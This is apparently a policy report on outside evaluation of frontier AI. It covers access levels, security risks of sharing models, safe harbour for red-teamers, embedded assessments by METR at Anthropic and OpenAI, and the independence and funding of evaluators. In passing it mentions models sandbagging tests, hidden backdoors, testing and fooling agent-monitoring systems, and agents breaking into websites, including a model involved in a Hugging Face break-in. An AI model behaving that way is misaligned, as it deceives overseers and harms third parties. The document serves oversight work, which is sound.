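An outside evaluator with a customer's account can test only the product the developer sells, with its safeguards on. To measure what the model can do without those safeguards, she needs the developer's help. The developer may hesitate because some of what she needs would also be valuable to a thief or a competitor. If she tries to get past the safeguards without permission, she may break the developer's terms of service.

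### Three levels of access

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read the answers and chain of thought, using helpful-only versions and with filters on or off | The model's standing instructions, the sensitive topics in its training data, its safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
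| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train it further on their own data and see how likely it was to choose each word | Also how the company ran its tests and how it sets up the model for users | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do and of how well its safeguards resist attack |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | The most accurate assessment of risk, including whether the company's own results hold up |

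Even AL1 gives evaluators much more than an ordinary customer gets. Its weakness is that they can only try prompts and see what happens, and nobody can try every prompt. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in every 1,000 tries. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in *n* tries is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

An evaluator has only a 9.5% chance of seeing the dangerous answer in 100 tries, and would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance. At AL2, if she knows the exact wording to look for, she may be able to calculate its probability from the model's own figures after a single query. She would still need many tries to find dangerous answers she hadn't thought of.

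Training a model further can bring out abilities that prompts don't reach, so it gives evaluators a better idea of what a determined attacker could get from the model. This matters most when customers can train the model themselves or download it.

At AL3, evaluators can look inside a model for signs that it is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The evidence that this kind of access finds more problems comes from models that anyone can download. When Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper, no outside evaluator had tried such access on a closed frontier model.

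They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the test. All three levels allow at least 20 working days for testing. Evaluators have often had far less. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones, repeat those that fail, or read a long internal report.

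One kind of access can't always make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator with a complete description of the training data may still need to look inside the model to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.

### What AISI asks for

AISI asks developers for a helpful-only model, control over the safeguards, permission to train the model further, the company's own test results and enough time for testing. In the January taxonomy, the helpful-only model and control over the safeguards belong to AL1, and further training belongs to AL2.

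Access to a company's internal results can range from a confirmation that they agree with the evaluator's to complete reports and transcripts. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Complete reports and transcripts let an evaluator see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. AISI would learn much more from the transcripts, but they might also contain details of dangerous pathogens or ways past the safeguards.

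AISI also asks companies not to log its tests, a request the taxonomy doesn't include. Logged prompts could give away AISI's test questions and reveal what the government knows about a threat. But without logs, a company would find it harder to tell whether somebody was misusing the access.

### What a company risks by opening up

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to identify the risks of each kind of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies. Google supported the work. Its Access–Risk Matrix covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators, although AISI needs many of the same kinds of access.

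The matrix gives a high rating where the access is a main route to the harm, a medium rating where it makes the harm noticeably easier, and a low rating where it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks a combination that the authors did not rate. These are some of the ratings:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
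| Prompts and answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall. Someone with this access could plant a backdoor or remove safety training, and the change would affect everyone who later used that copy.

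Sending prompts and reading the answers is among the least dangerous kinds of access, but a competitor who collects enough answers can use them to train a model that imitates the original. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models.

Evaluators who try to get past the safeguards of a model already on sale add little risk, because any customer can try the same attacks. The high rating for getting past safeguards is therefore less worrying than it looks. Helpful-only versions and models not yet on sale pose greater dangers.

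The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements of how often each harm occurs, and the RUSI paper describes them as indicative. Some of the threats are still hypothetical, but the paper includes a real case of a company losing control of a whole model it shared with researchers. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting what they could do with the files. The full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Meta could not get it back.

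Companies have several ways to reduce these risks:

- They can keep the model on their own servers and let evaluators work on it through a controlled connection, so that nobody can copy the files.
- They can give evaluators passwords that expire automatically when the test ends.
- They can require physical security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful.
- They can isolate any copy that evaluators are allowed to train further.
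- They can screen evaluators and agree how quickly each side must report a breach.

The RUSI paper makes companies responsible for most of the technical measures, and makes companies and evaluators jointly responsible for most of the rules and contracts. That seems fair, because only the company can build a controlled connection, and an evaluator who loses a laptop can undo much of the company's work.

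The paper also recommends that companies record and review evaluators' sessions, which conflicts with AISI's request. A company and a testing body could compromise by recording who connected, when, and how much they used the model, but not their prompts. These records would reveal a stolen account or unusually heavy use. They might not reveal a trusted evaluator who asked the model for help with a crime, so this compromise suits a government body with vetted staff better than a large group of academics.

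### When research breaks the terms of service

Many academics have no special access and buy an ordinary account. To test a model's safeguards, they have to try to make it misbehave, which companies' terms of service generally forbid. These rules are meant for criminals, but a researcher looking for a way past a safeguard does much the same thing, at least at first. The company could close her account, which would end the study, or threaten to sue her. Even if it did neither, the risk might lead her to choose a safer subject.

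In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour to protect people who test their systems in good faith. The legal part of the proposal was a promise not to sue these testers, and the technical part was protection from losing their accounts. The proposal also suggested that independent reviewers decide who qualifies, so that a company could not pick only the researchers it liked.

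The idea of a legal safe harbour for AI evaluators came from computer security. The US government's cyber defence agency, CISA, recommends that organisations publish a policy for people who find flaws in their systems, treat good-faith research under that policy as authorised and promise not to sue over it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend a similar promise in contracts between AI companies and evaluators, specifying which tests are protected and when the protection ends. A RUSI paper also includes safe-harbour terms among its proposed contract measures.

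But a researcher with an ordinary account has no negotiated contract that could include such a promise, so she depends on whatever policy the company publishes. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found wide differences between the major companies, some of which gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. A researcher who wants to compare five companies' models may therefore have to follow five sets of rules, and could be limited on all five models to the tests that the strictest set allows.

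A company's promise of legal protection covers only what the company itself will do. If a researcher's agent broke into someone else's website during a test, as happened to professional testers in the summer of 2026, that promise would not stop the website's owner from suing or the police from investigating. Academics who test agents therefore need secure systems as well as legal protection.

Evaluators also face a legal risk after the test, because a court may order them to hand over what they found. A court ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company that fears a similar order might tell its evaluators less. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the company about a court order, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

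### What the EU's code provides

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes further than a company's own policy. AI companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter commits them to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it tried early on to find qualified evaluators and failed. Companies may use the second exemption often while qualified evaluators are scarce.

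Appendix 3.4 of the code says that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests, and that evaluation teams should have the model's standing instructions, training data and past test results where these are relevant to the risk. After a model's release, Measure 3.5 commits companies to giving some outside evaluators free access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, and to the model's chain of thought.

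Measure 3.5 also contains something close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. A company that signs the code promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting weaknesses, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. But the company sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, and an academic who is turned down is covered only by the ordinary terms of service.

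The code is less exact about how deep the access must be. It calls for "appropriate" access, and companies can meet that standard through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as matching AL1, AL2 and AL3. If every company gives evaluators little access, "best practice" could come to require very little, although they note that following best practice is not always enough to comply. They think companies could safely offer AL2 now.

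### Working inside the company

Some risks are hard to judge even with full access to a model, because they depend on how the company uses it. An evaluator might want to know whether the company would notice if an AI agent on its network began to copy secret files. To answer, she would have to see the company's monitoring system, try to fool it and find out who responds to an alarm.

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company, with nearly the same access as its staff. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors work similarly. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Working on site can also be safer for the company, because evaluators use its computers in its offices and don't need sensitive access over the internet.

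METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier AI company in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents. Even on site, evaluators can lack the access and time they need. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's offices, where they had planned to spend two days but needed six. They could not query the model involved or examine OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and used AI agents for much of the work, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

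In September 2026, a team led by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, set out what later assessments should look like. In this paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues pose seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle in advance:

| Question | Main options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of AI agents; limits on what agents can do; whether models behave as intended | At least all three |
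| How do they gather evidence? | From systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | If they can't stay continuously, on a schedule and after serious events |
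| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that they came, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board; later, a government body for problems the company leaves unresolved |

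The paper recommends continuous assessment mainly because companies keep changing their systems. An evaluator who checks the monitoring in March may know little about how it works in June. She also spends much of a short visit learning how the company's systems work. And if the company decides when she comes, it may invite her when it expects a good result.

The drawback is that evaluators who share an office with company staff for a year may befriend them or hope to be hired. The paper suggests that colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings, and that evaluators wait before taking a job at the company they assessed. The waiting period would also protect the company if it covered jobs with competitors, but a waiting period could make recruitment harder in a field that already has too few people.

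Unannounced visits, which are common in food and drug manufacturing, would show how an AI company behaves when it hasn't had time to prepare. But the company may need time to vet visitors and give them computers, and some things are hard to fake even at short notice. Evaluators who are always on site would have less need for surprise visits.

Contact with staff is probably the hardest kind of access to write rules for. Employees know about weaknesses that nobody has written down, but a nervous employee may keep quiet or move a conversation to a channel that evaluators can't see. OpenAI's staff had reason to be nervous after the company dismissed three safety researchers.

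The paper recommends that a company grant any request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluators the reason. It also recommends giving evaluators the final say over their reports, with the company able to remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. But it also mentions contracts that would let a company withdraw before the findings are published. A company could use that right to suppress the findings that the public most needs to know. Evaluators could still reveal that the assessment had taken place, and readers might draw conclusions from that.

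### Anthropic lets METR in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access too. In the difficult negotiations that followed, both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

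On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

Under the agreement, Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

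Anthropic's staff still can't discuss the models' architecture with METR. Customer data and legally privileged information are also off limits, but few safety evaluators need either.

METR is the only group with this much access. Anthropic has three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions |
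| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

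The first tier conflicts with Anthropic's own view of what evaluators need. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the company's four conditions for outside evaluation of frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio lacks the last of these. Until the trial period ends, readers can't be sure they would learn about a finding Anthropic disliked, though a trial may be a sensible way to start with a new partner.

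Some critics doubt that six people are enough. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents and would inevitably miss things. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and long experience with them. Krell's firm sells security services, but METR's trouble with the Hugging Face transcripts supports his point about volume. Six people can still find serious problems in the areas they have time to examine, but they can't vouch for the rest of the company.

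### How redactions work in practice

Two of METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic show that evaluators can learn a lot without being embedded in the company, though the public may never see much of what they learn. The first concerned Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating its research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers drew on a version that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to say where its conclusions relied on this private evidence, so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

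In the second review, METR examined how fast Anthropic was developing its models. The company gave it test scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. When METR published its report on 5 November 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was speeding up the research would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

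His argument is reasonable, but a company could use it to hide almost anything about how it builds its models. The right to criticise redactions in public helps, because METR can warn readers if Anthropic redacts too much. McCandlish said that this review was separate from the embedded arrangement, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will use its redaction rights under that arrangement.

### OpenAI chooses four groups

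OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models, and Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for understanding how models behave. A single organisation is unlikely to have all the skills that the GovAI-led paper says such assessments need.

Critics said that OpenAI's terms fell short of the "employee-like" access that Altman had promised. The term is vague enough for both sides to claim they are right. An evaluator who has a laptop and a desk but must ask permission for every document doesn't have access like an employee's. The paper on embedded assessments offers a stricter definition, under which evaluators would have the same access to systems, staff and private information as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior researchers who study whether models behave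 as intended.

By that definition, Anthropic's terms fall just short, unless its own risk teams are also barred from discussing the models' architecture. For OpenAI, the most important details are whether evaluators can follow up an unexpected finding without a new agreement, how long they can stay, and whether the company can stop them from publishing. An evaluator with narrow access could still do excellent work, but OpenAI shouldn't describe the result as an assessment of the whole company.

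Both companies also chose their evaluators and agreed to the terms voluntarily. METR may have a contract and building access, but if the contract ends, neither the GovAI-led paper nor Anthropic's announcement would oblige the company to let METR back in.

### AISI's access can stop too

Even a government body can lose access, as AISI did in September 2026, for 17 days according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The AI minister announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models again, but he did not claim that the arrangement would last.

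Seventeen days is more than twice as long as AISI had to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an interruption of that length could use up all the time AISI had to warn a company before a release. AISI could still test the model after its release, but people would already be using it.

AISI could do little to prevent this. It can give companies fewer reasons to refuse it access by securing its systems well and keeping companies' secrets. But if, as reported, the White House asked the companies to hold back their models, a better relationship with Anthropic or OpenAI would not have removed that obstacle.

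A legal right to test models would give AISI a stronger position. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for its own evaluation and fine a company that refuses. Britain could pass a similar law and make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. But if the US government told a company to keep its new model from foreign testers, the company could obey both governments by delaying the model's launch in Britain.

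## Can evaluators stay independent of the companies they assess?

An evaluator can depend on an AI company for money, permission to test and information, and may belong to the same professional circle as its staff. Each of these ties can change what the evaluator reports, even if everyone involved is honest, and each needs a different remedy. An evaluator who takes no fee still needs the company's permission, and one with a legal right of access may still overlook the same problems as the company's staff.

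### Four kinds of dependence

A company can support an evaluator without paying it a fee. OpenAI gave METR computing credits for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. METR used them to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If models in that family tend to overlook certain kinds of misbehaviour, METR may have overlooked them too. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having another company's model reread a sample of the evidence. The credits also limited how much evidence METR could search.

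When evaluators need a company's permission to publish, the company can influence what readers see. SecureBio, for example, can publish its review of Anthropic's risk report only with Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic approved only the reassuring findings, readers would be misled even if every published sentence were true. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. But a reviewer who hopes for future access, as SecureBio may, has a reason to soften its wording.

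In one example of dependence on information, Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it completely, credibly or on time, which hampered later audits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, which recounts the case, recommends that evaluators be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result. Otherwise, an auditor who finds no fault in limited evidence may seem to have cleared the system, and a company could benefit from providing little evidence.

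Some of the dismissed researchers at the center of the OpenAI dispute had been in private contact with Ryan Greenblatt, one of METR's investigators, which shows how small the professional circle is. Nobody involved claimed that the contact had distorted METR's findings. But an investigator may believe a trusted contact too readily, or look hardest at the problems that worry them both. Forensic scientists have had to build safeguards against this kind of bias, which can affect even experts who intend to be fair.

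Some safeguards are simple. The paper proposes excluding evaluators who own shares in the company, or whose close relatives do, and barring evaluation firms from selling advice to companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction. These rules deal mainly with money and jobs, and nobody has a good way to measure how much an outlook shared with the company affects an evaluator's findings.

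### Who pays, and who chooses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies therefore had a reason to be lenient, and investors bought risky mortgage securities that carried the best ratings.

Shopping around can mislead people even if every evaluator ignores the money. Suppose that a system ought to fail, and that each evaluator has a 20% chance of honestly passing it by mistake. If a company can consult *k* evaluators whose errors are unrelated, and publish only the best result, its chance of getting a pass is:

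1 − 0.8ᵏ

The chance is 20% with one evaluator, about 49% with three, and about 67% with five. The increase would be smaller if the evaluators' errors were related. A rule that someone else must choose the evaluator brings the chance back to 20%, even if the company still pays.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays for the review. This suggests that an evaluator's independence may depend more on who chooses the evaluator than on who pays.

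| Who pays | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessed company | The company | The business that creates the risk bears the cost | Lenient evaluators get more work |
| Philanthropists | Donors, or the evaluator itself | The evaluator can criticise a company without losing a fee | Donors may lose interest, and can't grant access |
| A government | Officials or a grant panel | Can pay for questions no company would ask | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
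| A pooled fund | An administrator | Companies pay without choosing | Needs a law and several new institutions |

The large donations METR has received show how much philanthropy can help evaluators stay independent, since an organisation with several years of salaries promised can risk displeasing a company. Few evaluators have donors like that. A donor may also care about one kind of risk far more than others, or own shares in an AI company, so evaluators should disclose their donors as well as their clients.

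### How a pooled fund would work

Brundage and colleagues called for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the assessed company. The November 2026 paper offers the most detailed one, built around independent verification organisations, or IVOs. An IVO is a body that a public authority has licensed or designated to check AI systems against set criteria. The fund would work roughly as follows:

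1. A law makes AI companies pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work their systems are likely to need, with a sliding scale for smaller firms.
2. A designation body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for which kinds of work. An IVO that is competent to assess classroom tutors would not automatically qualify for cybersecurity.
3. A fund administrator collects the money. It sits within the designation body but has separate governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs take part. A public authority approves its budget, and an outside auditor checks its accounts every year.
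4. When a system needs an evaluation, IVOs bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
5. An allocation committee rejects bids that fall short on method, expertise or security, and compares prices only among the rest. It can rotate work between qualified IVOs. The company may object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but can't pick a replacement.
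6. If the company refuses to hand over information, it must propose an alternative. An arbitration authority makes the final decision.
7. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages. A favourable result earns it nothing extra, and neither does a long list of failures.

The administrator would also set aside money for repeating tests, retesting systems after repairs and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto this work. A separate account would pay for training, shared methods and new entrants, much as AISI's grants do now.

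The cost looks manageable. In the staffing example, a testing body needed about 27 people to cover 24 models a year. Even at METR's highest advertised salary of $503,000, their salaries would total about $13.6 million a year. Five companies splitting that equally would each pay about $2.7 million, before computing and other costs.

### Where the fund could fail

Most of these institutions don't exist, according to the paper, which lists the designation body, the administrator and the organisations that would certify individual evaluators among those still to be built or given the task. If a legislature passed only the fee, nobody would be qualified to spend the money it raised.

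Time is a bigger problem than the paper suggests. It reports that leading companies release a new model about every two months, or roughly every 43 working days. If an evaluation takes at least 20 of those days, at most about 23 remain for bids, security checks, contracts and any arbitration. If the administrator held a competition for each model, a company could easily replace its model before the report was finished. The administrator could avoid this by choosing several IVOs once a year and assigning them as models arrive.

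A fixed plan might also lead evaluators to ignore unexpected findings, which are often the ones they learn most from. Payment depends partly on whether the IVO followed its approved plan, and changes to scope or budget need review, which adds paperwork. The plan should probably reserve some days for open exploration.

Rotation also needs enough evaluators. If only three organisations can test a model's biological knowledge, and one of them has a conflict of interest, the committee has only two to choose from. All three would also know that the administrator couldn't easily punish poor work.

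The fund would make evaluators depend on the administrator instead of the companies. That is an improvement if the administrator is honest and competent, but a single captured committee could distort many evaluations. The paper proposes fixed terms, published rules and outside audits to guard against this. These safeguards are sensible, but companies would still have a strong incentive to lobby the public authority that approves the fund's budget.

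### Company money in the Alignment Project

OpenAI and other companies contribute to AISI's Alignment Project. It resembles the Health Effects Institute, an American organisation that studies air pollution with money from the government and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee and review the institute's research independently of its sponsors. In the Alignment Project, AISI's researchers and an independent panel chose who received funding, so under the published procedure no company could use the project to reward an academic who was friendly to it.

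It does less well on continued funding and publication. Contributions are voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could decline to pay for another round. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, has the same weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. AISI also said that restrictions on publication might depend partly on who funded the project. It would help if AISI published who funded each project and any restrictions the funder imposed.

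The risk is smaller here than in an audit, because most of the researchers are looking for ways to make AI systems safer, not judging whether OpenAI's latest model is safe to release. Company money could still steer them towards work that companies find useful, and that would be hard to detect from a list of winners. Voluntary contributions would be much harder to defend if AISI used the same fund to pay for tests of the contributors' products.

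### Governments begin to license evaluators

Governments can also influence evaluators by deciding who may call themselves an evaluator, or by requiring companies to hire one. American states began to do both in 2026.

| Measure | What it requires | Of whom | Status and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Criteria and procedures for designating IVOs | The state's Government Operations Agency | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
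| California AB 1405 | Registration before selling or conducting certain AI audits | AI auditors | Became law 9 September 2026; applies from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent compliance audit every year | Large frontier developers | Signed July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A pilot with up to five approved IVOs; companies can choose whether to take part | The state's consumer protection department | Enacted May 2026 |
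| Federal FRONTIER AI Act (H.R. 9925) | An assessment by a licensed IVO every six months | Very large frontier developers | Introduced July 2026; not law as of October |

California's SB 813 doesn't require AI developers to hire an independent verification organization, or IVO (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO may charge the company it assesses the market rate, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must remain free of the company's control and tell the state each year about relevant changes in its funding. But the company still chooses its evaluator, and SB 813 doesn't prevent it from shopping around for a lenient one.

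Earlier drafts of the law would have given companies a much stronger reason to look for the easiest certifier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that gave civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes another, under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to accept its conclusion.

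The idea came from Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. BSA, a trade group for software companies, opposed the bill, arguing that a state scheme was premature and that the bill did too little to ensure that IVOs were competent. The companies BSA represents might have to pay for such checks, but its objection about competence is fair, because California has to write criteria for a profession that has not yet agreed what its members should know.

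AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these auditors must register with the state and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version also banned them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final summary omits that ban, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

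Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit requirement as the first in any state.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must receive all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This gives auditors a legal claim to information that voluntary agreements can't provide. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

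However, the audit checks only whether a company has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which includes following the framework it wrote for itself. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without running any herself. The penalties are also small for companies this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and $3 million for later violations.

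Connecticut is trying the idea in a small pilot under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). An outside policy institute must evaluate the pilot and recommend what to do next, according to an analysis of the bill by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Companies that pass get some support for their defense if they are sued, which may attract participants but again gives them a reason to prefer a lenient IVO.

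The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Commerce Department license IVOs to check that companies are reducing catastrophic risks. CAISI, part of that department, would help write the standards. A separate discussion draft in Congress would have CAISI itself license the evaluators. Both proposals would give more work to a small centre whose position is unsettled. The draft would also make CAISI supervise organisations that do the same work as its own staff. The November paper recommends that a designation body not run evaluations at all.

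If Congress passes a law with equivalent audits, Illinois can let companies follow it instead of the state's rules. That would spare companies duplicate audits, but a weakness in the federal scheme could then affect Illinois too.

### Do the experts think too much alike?

These laws don't solve the problem that evaluators and company staff often know one another and belong to similar schools of thought about AI risk. A licence doesn't show whether two evaluators learned to worry about the same things. The November paper cites research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, which warns of a "monoculture". In the error formula from earlier, a shared outlook raises ρ.

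The paper's larger criticism is that this circle concentrates on catastrophes and neglects ordinary harm. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. That definition would not cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of applicants or an AI tutor that taught children badly. Yet 91% of North American respondents to one survey said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business, and those organisations need to know how it works for their own staff and customers.

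Testing the underlying model can't fully show whether a particular use needs an independent check. The same model might screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and perhaps only the screening would justify a check. Employment lawyers or applicants with disabilities may be the best people to judge that use, but few of them work in AI safety.

Specialists make a good case against excluding every evaluator with ties to the companies. Very few people can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Most of them will have met people from the companies, and some will have worked there. Excluding them all would make the evaluation more independent but much less likely to find the danger. People surveyed for a Virginia study considered independent verification organizations most useful where harm could be severe or hard to reverse, and rated technical expertise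 as the most important condition for a credible check.

The accusation of narrowness is also only partly true, because Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, alongside misuse, unintended behaviour and theft. The critics have interests too, since two of the paper's four authors organise a project at Virginia State University that tests AI in real-world use, the kind of work they want IVOs to do more of.

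The two sides need different evaluators more than they need to agree. A government could fund specialists to test for weapons and cyberattack risks, and separate groups, chosen with help from hospitals, schools or employers, to test everyday uses. For the most dangerous subjects, it could ask an expert from another field to review the specialists' reasoning. A virologist from a public health agency might notice an assumption that people in AI safety share, even if she couldn't have designed the test.

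### When the government has its own priorities

Evaluators who rely on public money are exposed to the government's priorities, which can distort the public evidence. After the White House halted the American centre's public reports, the two assessments that still appeared were both of Chinese models. Both may be accurate, but a reader who saw only those two would learn nothing about the faults of American systems.

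National security priorities also affect which research gets funded. A security agency will care more about cyberattacks than about unfair hiring, and may classify what it finds. AISI's new name suggests a focus on security, although its Systemic grants have paid for research on courts, hospitals and workplaces. A university that relied on one security-minded funder might stop proposing other subjects, even if no one told it to.

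Licensing adds to this power. An official who dislikes an evaluator's conclusions could question her qualifications, or write criteria that only certain organisations can meet. The paper suggests that a non-governmental body could license evaluators instead, much as ABET accredits American engineering degrees. The body would have some protection from elections and government salary limits, but it would need its own secure income and someone to hold it to account.

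A mixture of funders is probably the best available protection for an evaluator's independence. An evaluator with money from a government, a foundation and a compulsory industry fund can keep working if one of them withdraws. But if all three want the same kind of research, the mixture protects her budget without widening the range of work in the field.

### Stating how much an assessment can support

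Since no evaluator will be perfectly independent, readers need to know how much each assessment relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose, which describe how much confidence an assessment's conclusion deserves. AALs are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what evaluators can see and do.

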